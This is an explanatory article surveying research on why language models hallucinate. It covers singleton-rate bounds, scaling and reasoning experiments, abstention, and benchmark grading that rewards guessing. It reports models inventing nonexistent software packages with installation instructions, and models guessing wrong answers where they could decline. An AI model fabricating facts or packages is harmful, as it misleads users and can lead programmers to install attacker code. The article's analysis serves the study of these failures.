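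A program can learn to recognize ungrammatical or misspelled sentences that it has never seen, so err_iiv in Theorem 1 can be close to zero. If a model misjudged 0.5% of spellings, the theorem would give a minimum error rate of at most 1%. For the birthdays of strangers, err_iiv stays near 50% and the minimum is near 100%, however good the model is. Because the theorem gives only a minimum, a low value doesn't prove that a model will write correctly. The trigram models described earlier made grammatical errors because they could not represent the pattern, even though it was there to learn. Once a model can represent grammatical rules, more text helps it learn them, but it can't learn Ana Ruiz's birthday from text about other people.

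Many facts are partly predictable. A person who finished school in 1995 was probably born around 1977, so a model can narrow down the year of birth but not the day. By contrast, Kalai and Vempala call an arithmetic statement such as "572 < 120,523" systematic because it follows from a rule. They see no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong, even if those two numbers never appeared together in its training data.

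### Errors with other causes

Models also make mistakes about systematic facts, so the singleton rate can't be the only cause of false statements. Another cause is a model poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably by first spelling the word out in its reasoning. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference must lie in the models.

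Invented references are harder to explain by singletons. An article's title usually appears on the author's website, in library catalogues and in other articles, so few titles should be singletons. Yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases. The singleton bound doesn't account for these errors, but they don't contradict it, because it is only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and Vempala also mention limited capacity, since the network has to encode many other kinds of information.

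Models also make errors on unfamiliar questions. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" The training data may contain nothing similar except ordinary comparisons, in which lead is heavier. Other questions are too hard to compute. A model can't work out the contents of a well-encrypted message without the key, for example, and should say so if a user asks for them.

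A model can also copy falsehoods from its training text. Unlike a singleton, such a falsehood may appear there many times. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans called these errors "imitative falsehoods" and introduced TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure them. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A 2025 review, *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, lists TruthfulQA among the tests developed because word-overlap scores such as BLEU don't measure factual accuracy.

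Copied misconceptions are easier to correct than missing facts. Developers can look up the right answer about knuckles and train the model to give it, but they can't do the same for millions of birthdays that appear in the training text once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training reduced copied misconceptions.

### Whether a model has to guess

Despite the title of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala explain in their introduction that hallucination can be avoided. Kalai and colleagues show how easy it would be to build a system that never hallucinates. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use for most of what people ask chatbots to do.

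Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because a base model learns how often writers say it, and writers say it about gaps in their own knowledge rather than the model's. If writers say "I don't know" 10% of the time when someone's birthday comes up, a calibrated model will do so about 10% of the time, even for people whose birthdays it has never seen. Models have to be taught to recognize their own ignorance in post-training, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the limited success of that training to tests that reward guessing.

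Giving up calibration does not generally prevent hallucination either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, measure how much probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data, and call this its innovation rate. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If one in 365 unseen birthday claims is true, then on average 364 out of every 365 new claims will be false, whether the model spreads its guesses across many dates or always guesses the same one. Under these assumptions, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never stating anything new.

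Das and Srivastava also rule out the possibility that a large enough corpus would remove hallucination. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds becomes useless as the corpus grows, and they needed an extra assumption to rule this out. Das and Srivastava don't need that assumption, but their minimum for hallucination is the probability of missing facts divided by the number of possible facts plus one. With a million possible facts, this minimum is far too small to matter in practice.

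Their framework also defines a fact unusually, as anything that the source of the training data might contain. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia would count as a hallucination. In their main experiment, they trained simple word-counting models on about 2,350 customer reviews and had people and language models judge whether each new text could be a review. The innovation rate closely tracked the share they rejected. This tested whether the text made sense more than whether it was true, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

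The most doubtful assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that if this were true, scientific discovery would be practically impossible. A chemist who proposes a new material can't be sure that it exists, but the proposal is much more likely to be right than a random formula. Kalai and Vempala limit their theory to arbitrary facts, excluding anything that follows from a rule. Uzunoglu and colleagues reply that discoveries fit neither category, because they often start as plausible guesses.

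They therefore divide unseen statements into a small "frontier" of plausible candidates and a vast number of arbitrary ones. If the candidates that a model proposes have a probability γ of being true, then

discoveries / false candidates = γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.5 the model makes one discovery for every false candidate, and at γ = 0.1 it makes one for every nine false candidates. So hallucination is partly a consequence of saying anything new. These errors may be acceptable in a laboratory that tests every proposal, but they aren't when a user wants to know the date of a court hearing.

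### Experiments on the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction by varying how often facts were repeated in the training data. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training example listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. A bigram model can easily join an actor from one film to the director of another, so false combinations are common. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

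The direction agrees with the theory, but the hallucination rate is only about half the singleton rate. The bound allows for this because it subtracts miscalibration, which also increased. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied too much between models and data sets for a formula to predict hallucination rates. They treat the theory as a guide to what raises or lowers the rate.

They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies. The share of singletons ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons again produced fewer hallucinations and learned faster.

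Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose. On training data with 27.65% singletons, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. T5-Small's hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly at its previous level. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, but hallucination remained high. Miao and Kearns believe the repetition made the model overconfident about certain facts, so it wrote about them more often and guessed less.

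This result supports the role of calibration, but late repetition isn't a general remedy. It increased hallucination in the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination in those models by 8% to 10%. A model that favors repeated facts may also bring them up where they don't belong. Kalai and colleagues cite the study as largely confirming their theory, but Kalai and Vempala reviewed it, so their endorsement adds little independent support.

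Uzunoglu and colleagues trained larger models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, which have 20 and 12 billion adjustable numbers, on a database of materials as it stood in November 2024. They then asked the models to predict formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Each question gave the chemical elements, the desired properties and some information about the crystal structure. The models got more new formulas right when the training data contained more singletons. A second task, predicting changes to DNA sequences, gave the same result.

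To see whether hallucinations increased too, the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on materials held back from the 2024 database. As the theory predicts, both correct new formulas and false ones became more common as the share of singletons rose. Discoveries also increased when every training set had the same number of element combinations, so variety in the data alone does not explain the effect. But when the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, calibration worsened and extra singletons no longer brought more discoveries.

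These experiments test a looser idea than the original, because a singleton in the materials task is a combination of elements that occurs once. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so they would count as two examples of one combination. A model can learn something about one from the other, but it can't learn anything about one person's birthday from another's.

Evidence from a commercial model supports the theory less. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined how models assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts. Many of the codes GPT-5.2 invented appeared only a few times each, but rare concepts were barely more likely than common ones to lead to an invented code. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the hallucination rate was −0.04, so frequency accounted for less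 than 0.2% of the variation.

That link is much weaker than a simple reading of the theory would suggest. But the researchers counted how often each concept occurred in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, which may be a poor guide to how often its code number appears in a chatbot's training data. The theory is also about base models, and GPT-5.2 had been post-trained. A direct test would have to count how often each fact appears in a commercial model's training data and compare the model's error rates before and after post-training. Only the companies that build these models have the data to do this.

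## What larger models correct and what they leave

No model, however large, can learn a fact that is missing from its training data. But many false statements have other causes, and a larger model might make fewer of them.

"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training data, or the computation used to answer, which is mostly the reasoning the model generates before its reply. All three often grow together, because companies tend to train their larger models on more text and add reasoning to their best ones, so comparing a small old model with a large new one can't show which change made the difference. Most experiments from 2026 compare models with different numbers of parameters, and some switch reasoning on and off in a single model. Experiments that change only the pretraining data are rare because they require training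 a large model several times.

### Requests for things that don't exist

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests, nearly all of them impossible to fulfil as written. Some were theoretically impossible, such as counting exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data with a fixed amount of memory. Others named plausible software that doesn't exist, such as "dotenv-vault-lite", supposedly a package (ready-made code that programmers download) for loading a program's settings. A good response would point out the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

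The table shows how often models of each size gave an invented solution. The last column covers only packages for JavaScript and Rust, two programming languages with large public package collections.

| Parameters | Theoretically impossible | Invented software of all kinds | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
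| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, invented instructions for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. For one of them, dotenv-vault-lite, it supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. This is dangerous because attackers can register a name that models tend to invent, and a programmer who follows the instructions then installs the attacker's code.

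Larger models probably handle theoretical limits better because textbooks and forums explain those limits many times, but no text lists the packages that nobody has published. Invented names look just like real ones, so a model would need to remember nearly every real name to notice an invented one. Models did much better when the name had a visible flaw. They accepted a misspelled version of a real package name 14% of the time, compared with 94% for an invented JavaScript package with a normal-looking name.

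These 17 models differ in more than size, including their age, training data and purpose. Dasu and colleagues also ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters with those parameters rounded to save memory, which may have made the smaller models look worse. The comparison that comes closest to isolating size is between two OpenAI models that share a training recipe, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B. Each invented solutions to 46% of all the requests. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on invented software (80% against 79%). But the two models are more alike than their total sizes suggest, because each uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token, 3.6 billion in the smaller and 5.1 billion in the larger.

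Models also invented solutions more often when asked for an example "for our internal docs" (64% of the time) than when the request came from someone learning the language (43%). The study's percentages therefore depend on its prompts, and they may not apply to the leading commercial models, which it did not include.

### Recognizing a subject and getting its details right

Knowledge of real people, places and works improves more clearly with size. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database with about 118 million entries. They asked 25 models to write a 200-word overview of each subject and include three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children. A program compared each reply with a reference description to see whether it was about the right subject and, if so,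 checked the three facts.

When they attempted an answer, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed the first check 54.75% of the time, compared with 11.91% for larger commercial models. The difference in errors of detail was smaller, with about 52% of the facts wrong in the smaller models' replies and about 27% in the larger models'.

However, the test counts a fact as wrong if the model leaves it out, so some of these errors are omissions. It also scores details only in replies that pass the first check. Small models presumably pass mostly on famous subjects, whose details are easier to get right, while larger models also pass on obscure ones. The test may therefore understate how much larger models improve on details.

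Larger models also gave fewer replies with two or three wrong facts (19.09%, compared with 52.91% for smaller models), but about 40% of their replies still had exactly one. A reader who checks only one of the three facts in such a reply will probably pick a correct one and miss the error.

Commercial models differ from small open ones in many ways besides size, so pairs from the same family are more informative. These are the results for four pairs, with the smaller model first:

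| Models | Wrong subject | Wrong details | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → 405B | 44% → 11% | 52% → 27% | 31% → 38% |
| gpt-oss 20B → 120B | 50% → 23% | 52% → 42% | 56% → 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini → GPT-4.1 | 22% → 11% | 38% → 29% | 0.4% → 0.3% |
| GPT-5 mini → GPT-5 | 8% → 8% | 28% → 24% | 50% → 10% |

In three of the pairs, the larger model was much better at recognizing the subject. GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5, but only on the half of the questions it answered. The gpt-oss models differed clearly on this test, though they did equally badly on the impossible programming requests. The larger one's extra parameters seem to have helped it recognize real things but not notice invented ones.

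### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

A model that gets a detail wrong may never have learned it, or may have learned it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to where the fact appears and had it supply the missing name or date. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

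In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. The share it had stored but couldn't recall grew, reaching as much as 40% without reasoning. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning.

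Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

The definitions account for part of the gap between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model usually succeeded on either of two tasks when given the passage. It counted as recalled only if the model usually succeeded on all four questions without the passage. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 66% of the time. The passage may also contain clues that let a model guess a fact it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to include it in training data. Their results don't conflict with the singleton bound, which concerns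 facts that appear in the training data once or not at all.

### Wrong answers despite probability on the right one

Greater size might also make some errors more common. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities Llama and Qwen models assigned to possible first tokens of a short answer. For each question, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the correct answer. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2.

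In one example, the correct answer is St. Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" (for "Cathedral") 0.131 and "St" 0.115, which together with a few rarer forms add up to about 0.50. But greedy decoding chose "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", because its probability of 0.312 was higher than that of any single correct form.

Between 16% and 47% of wrong answers from instruction-tuned models were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size. The table gives the counts for the Llama models, each of which answered about 3,000 questions. The last column counts correct answers that also had a total of at least 0.2.

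| Parameters | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Share of wrong answers | Correct answers above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 403 |
| 3 billion | 2,054 | 577 | 28% | 904 |
| 8 billion | 2,018 | 657 | 33% | 941 |
| 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 1,288 |

The larger models made fewer errors overall, and the mix of errors changed. Commitment failures, in which a model gives the correct answer a substantial probability but still answers wrongly, rose from 401 for the smallest Llama to 780 for the largest. Their rate fell from 50% to 38%, because the number of questions on which the model gave the correct answer a substantial probability rose faster, from 804 to 2,068. Yeom and colleagues' conclusion that larger models fail more often on what they know therefore holds for the number of failures but not for the rate.

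The definition is also looser than the phrase "knowing the answer" suggests. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model began with a token that fits the correct answer but completed it wrongly, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" may have come from Levine rather than Smith. In the remaining cases, as with the cathedral, the first token was already wrong. These cases are better evidence that the correct answer was available to the model, and their share of wrong answers rose from 3.3% in the smallest Llama to 10.2% in the largest.

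Instruction tuning seems to make such errors more confident. When instruction-tuned Llama models chose a wrong first token despite giving the right answer substantial probability, the wrong token's average probability was 0.33 in the smallest model and 0.49 in the largest. In the base models, it rose only from 0.26 to 0.33. But commitment failures also grew from 18% to 40% of the base models' errors, so instruction tuning can't be the main reason for the change in the mix of errors.

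These findings cover only answers of a few words. For answers in full sentences, the paper's main text and an appendix contradict each other. The main text reports that when one Qwen model answered wrongly, it had given the correct answer an average probability of 0.77 at the decisive step, while the appendix reports a probability of almost zero.

### Errors that lead to further errors

In longer replies, one error can lead to another, which researchers call snowballing. A chatbot that wrongly gives Darwin's year of birth as 1805 may go on to say that he was 26 when the *Beagle* sailed in 1831. That age follows from the wrong birth year, and he was actually 22.

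In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that hallucinations snowball faster in larger models. He had models from the Qwen3, Llama and OLMo families write long answers with reasoning switched off. Claude divided each answer into claims and searched the web for support. The table shows how often a Qwen3 model's next claim was unsupported, depending on whether the previous claim was supported. It covers only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which partly accounts for some topics being harder than others.

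| Parameters | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio rises with size, but both error rates fall. After an error, the largest model in the table was less likely than the smallest to make another. The difference between the two columns is 6 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 or 21 points for the others, so by this measure snowballing hardly changes above 1.7 billion parameters.

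Chakrabarti also compared the beginning of each answer with its end. His most striking figure is that the deterioration within an answer grows up to 39 times with size. He measured it as

deterioration = (error rate at the end − error rate at the start) / error rate at the start

The factor of 39 comes from biographies. The error rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose by 5.8%, from 90.1% to about 95%, while that of the 32-billion-parameter version rose by 229.6%, from 13.8% to about 45%. The smaller model's error rate could not have risen by more than 11%, since an error rate can't exceed 100%.

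Odds (the number of unsupported claims for each supported one) have no such ceiling. On questions about many subjects, the odds of an unsupported claim grew between the start and end of an answer by a factor of 1.5 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.1 in the largest. Larger models may therefore get worse faster within an answer, but by far less than the factor of 39 suggests, and they still make fewer errors at the end.

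It is also uncertain how many of the later errors result from the earlier ones. A model that knows little about someone's childhood may get several consecutive claims about it wrong, even if none of them causes the next. To test for a causal link, Chakrabarti used a larger model from the same family as a reference. Where the two models disagreed strongly, he reduced the probability of the tokens on which their disagreement was most unusual, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%, based on labels from Claude that nobody checked by hand. The result suggests that much of the later error is avoidable, but the improvement may not come entirely from breaking a chain of errors, because the larger model also supplied information about which tokens to avoid.

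### Larger models and avoided questions

The claim that larger models are less reliable predates these papers. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The early models often avoided questions. Larger models with more training in following instructions answered more questions correctly, but they also gave plausible wrong answers much more often to questions the early models would have avoided.

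Later models no longer follow one pattern in how often they decline to answer. In KGHaluBench, GPT-4.1 declined only 0.33% of the questions, while Claude Opus 4.1 declined 36.87% and GPT-5 mini 49.67%. The larger model declined more often in the Llama pair but less often in the other three pairs. How often a model declines now seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on its size.

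How often a model declines to answer can have a large effect on its error rate. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave an answer about the right subject 38.8% of the time. Llama declined most of the other questions and wrote about the wrong subject 30% of the time, while Gemma seldom declined and wrote about the wrong subject 58.67% of the time.

Models can also refuse impossible requests and still attempt possible ones. Dasu and colleagues included 91 solvable programming tasks, and the models refused in only one of their 1,547 responses to them. MiniMax-M3, one of the largest models, refused 60% of the impossible requests, while the much smaller and older CodeLlama 7B refused 3%.

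### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning can improve a model's answers to factual questions, such as who the tenth king of Nepal was, though it is less clear why it helps there than in mathematics, where one step leads to the next. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this by switching reasoning on and off in the same models, without web search. The switch changes the computation but not the parameters or training data. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 21% to about 28% on one set of factual questions and from 46% to about 57% on another.

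Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the reasoning contains. When the researchers replaced Gemini's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose to 26% and 55%. On the first set of questions, adding filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens, after which they declined.

The content of the reasoning also helps. When the researchers drew up to 100 answers to each question and counted it as solved if any was correct, real reasoning led to more solved questions than filler did. Gemini named the wrong king of Nepal without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the earlier kings and then answered correctly. It also answered correctly with reasoning switched off when the prompt included the facts it had recalled, even though the researchers had removed any that gave away the answer. A related fact apparently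 makes the right name more probable.

Calderon and colleagues similarly concluded that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has already learned. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts it hadn't stored.

The recalled facts can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each of its recalled facts with web search. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of the answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the difference shrank but remained. Choosing only attempts whose recalled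 facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second.

Reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) calls this "thinking-induced hallucination". It compares a model's answers with and without reasoning to find the questions the model answers correctly only without it. It suggests that these errors occur because longer reasoning adds no new evidence about an uncertain fact but gives the model more opportunities to confuse one person or thing with another. An average gain in accuracy can hide these errors because reasoning also corrects wrong answers to other questions.

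A model can become more accurate without making fewer false statements. If reasoning leads it to attempt questions it would otherwise have declined, it can give more correct answers and more false ones. KGHaluBench includes two DeepSeek models of the same size, V3 and the reasoning model R1. R1 declined 2% of the questions, compared with 6% for V3. R1 wrote about the wrong subject slightly more often (27% against 26%) but got slightly fewer details wrong (33.5% against 35.9%).

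Results on impossible programming requests are just as mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, invented solutions to 68% of them, while Qwen2.5-Coder, a non-reasoning model of the same size, did so for 37%. The two models also had different post-training, so reasoning may not be the cause of the gap. Another reasoning model, MiniMax-M3, had the best result in the study, at 23%. It was the only model that did much better than the others on invented software, though it still accepted half of the invented JavaScript and Rust packages.

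MiniMax-M3 also gave no answer to 28 of the 361 prompts, including 8 solvable ones, because its reasoning reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. When the researchers raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, it answered 23 of the 28 and reached the new limit on the other five.

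## Admitting ignorance instead of guessing

Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or too uncertain, for example by replying "I don't know". It differs from a safety refusal, such as declining to explain how to make a nerve agent, where the model may be able to answer correctly. A model that runs out of tokens while reasoning also gives no answer, but it hasn't indicated that the answer is unknown or too uncertain.

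Vague hedging isn't abstention. A model asked for Ana Ruiz's birthday might reply, "It could be in the spring, although sources differ." This still suggests a season, and the reader can't tell whether the model has any evidence for it. But a less specific answer can be honest. If a model has learned only that someone was born in autumn, "sometime in autumn" is a better answer than "September 30" or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also mention leaving out doubtful details and asking the user a question. Most tests have no separate category for these options and only count replies as right, wrong or, in some tests, unanswered.

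Saying "I don't know" more often helps only if the model says it mainly when it would otherwise be wrong. The first neural chatbots, by contrast, said it in response to all kinds of questions.

### The argument from grading

The statistics of pretraining explain why a base model guesses, but post-training could teach it to stop. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models encourages guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A language model therefore scores best if it always answers, just as a student does best on such an exam by leaving no blanks.

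Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first model declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all 40 and, on average, scores 64 but gives 36 false answers. A leaderboard that shows only the scores ranks the second model higher.

"I don't know" scores zero, no guess can score less, and at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. So some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Kalai and colleagues conclude that optimizing models for these tests reinforces guessing.

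The proof holds for any test graded this way, but the benefit of guessing varies. Random guesses earn on average 25 points per 100 questions with four options each, but only about 0.3 points per 100 questions about strangers' birthdays. Test scores therefore give developers a good reason to want models to guess on multiple-choice questions, but almost no reason to want them to invent birthdays. A model might learn to guess where guessing raises its score and then guess everywhere, but the paper doesn't test this.

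Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10. Admitting ignorance can earn partial credit there, but possibly less than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Four of the ten, including WildBench, use language models as graders, which may occasionally accept a wrong answer that sounds right.

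Some of the nine, however, don't test factual knowledge. SWE-bench, for example, has models repair software and runs tests on the result. A failed attempt does little harm there because the tests catch it. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an announcement by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, says that attempts that might not work can be useful in programming, but that models should never make up facts.

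Leaderboards have also changed since 2025. Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used ranking called the Intelligence Index. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks with right-or-wrong grading, and added a test that penalizes wrong answers. The company's separate Decision Index uses the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, another of the nine, with an added option to decline.

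### From test scores to training

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that models guess because developers train them to score well on benchmarks. Developers have a motive to do this because they advertise their scores, but Kalai and colleagues don't show that it causes the guessing.

The GPT-4 measurements mentioned earlier do show that post-training can damage calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 points after post-training. But this training relied heavily on which replies people preferred, so GPT-4 may have become overconfident because people favored confident answers rather than because of exam-style grading.

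In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao found that ordinary reinforcement learning could reduce how often models declined to answer unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up a tenth of the training data, the models largely recovered the ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect in *AbstentionBench* (2025). Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average across 20 sets of questions, including ones with false premises or missing details.

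Training a model with rewards for correct answers can cause it to guess. This doesn't show that developers choose these rewards because of leaderboards. They also choose them because a program can easily check the answer to a mathematics problem, while judging whether a model should have declined to answer requires an estimate of how likely it was to be correct.

Grading probably encourages guessing, but developers still have a good deal of choice in how often their models guess. Companies competing on the same leaderboards have produced very different models. In a November 2025 test, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to get right, while Claude 4.5 Haiku did so for 26%.

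### A stated confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few more hallucination tests would help while most of the main ones reward guessing. They would change the main ones instead. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than a fraction t confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability p of being right,

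expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p = t and positive when p is larger, so answering raises the expected score exactly when the model's confidence p is above the threshold t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The first version of the paper prints 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds.) A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should say "I don't know". One that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. Other thresholds give these results:

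| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% sure | Expected score at 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Some human exams have also penalized wrong answers. The SAT, an American college admission test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on five-option questions. This corresponds to a threshold of 0.2, so a random guess gained nothing on average.

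Earlier hallucination tests also penalized errors, but most didn't tell the model how large the penalty was. A model that rarely answers when unsure then has an advantage only if the penalty happens to be high. If the test states a threshold, one model can do well at every setting by adjusting how readily it answers, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. A tester can check for this by repeating the questions at several thresholds. At t = 0.9, for instance, at least 90% of the answers the model gives should be right.

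The method depends on the model estimating p well. A model that estimates p at 0.95 but is right only half the time will answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of one point per question. The penalty reveals this overconfidence, but correcting it requires further training.

Choosing t is also difficult outside a test, because users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. A wrong film title matters less than a wrong drug dose. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the product and the user. Giving each reply a single mark is crude for a biography with 30 facts, because a model can be sure of the birthplace but unsure of the year of marriage.

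### How AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that Artificial Analysis added to its index. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones. The researchers also tried them on leading models to make sure the questions were hard enough, so error rates are higher than they would be for everyday questions.

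Models must answer from memory, without web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, a fuel, to one decimal place in a given unit. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

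Jackson and colleagues report two main measures besides accuracy:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt, but this test doesn't. A model that interprets "confident" as 90% sure will score lower because it declines questions it would probably have got right.

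The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, so a test that counted only correct answers would have ranked them equal. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so of the other 61 questions in every 100, it answered about 49 wrongly and declined or partly answered 12. Its index was therefore 39 − 49 = −10. Grok 4's rate was 64%, so it answered about 39 wrongly and declined or partly answered 22, which gave it an index close to zero.

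Leaving out partial answers, 49 of GPT-5's 88 answers were false, or about 56%. The 81% rate is easy to misread as this share. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% of questions correctly but had the highest index in the paper, 4.8, because it gave about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions. It was one of only three models with an index above zero.

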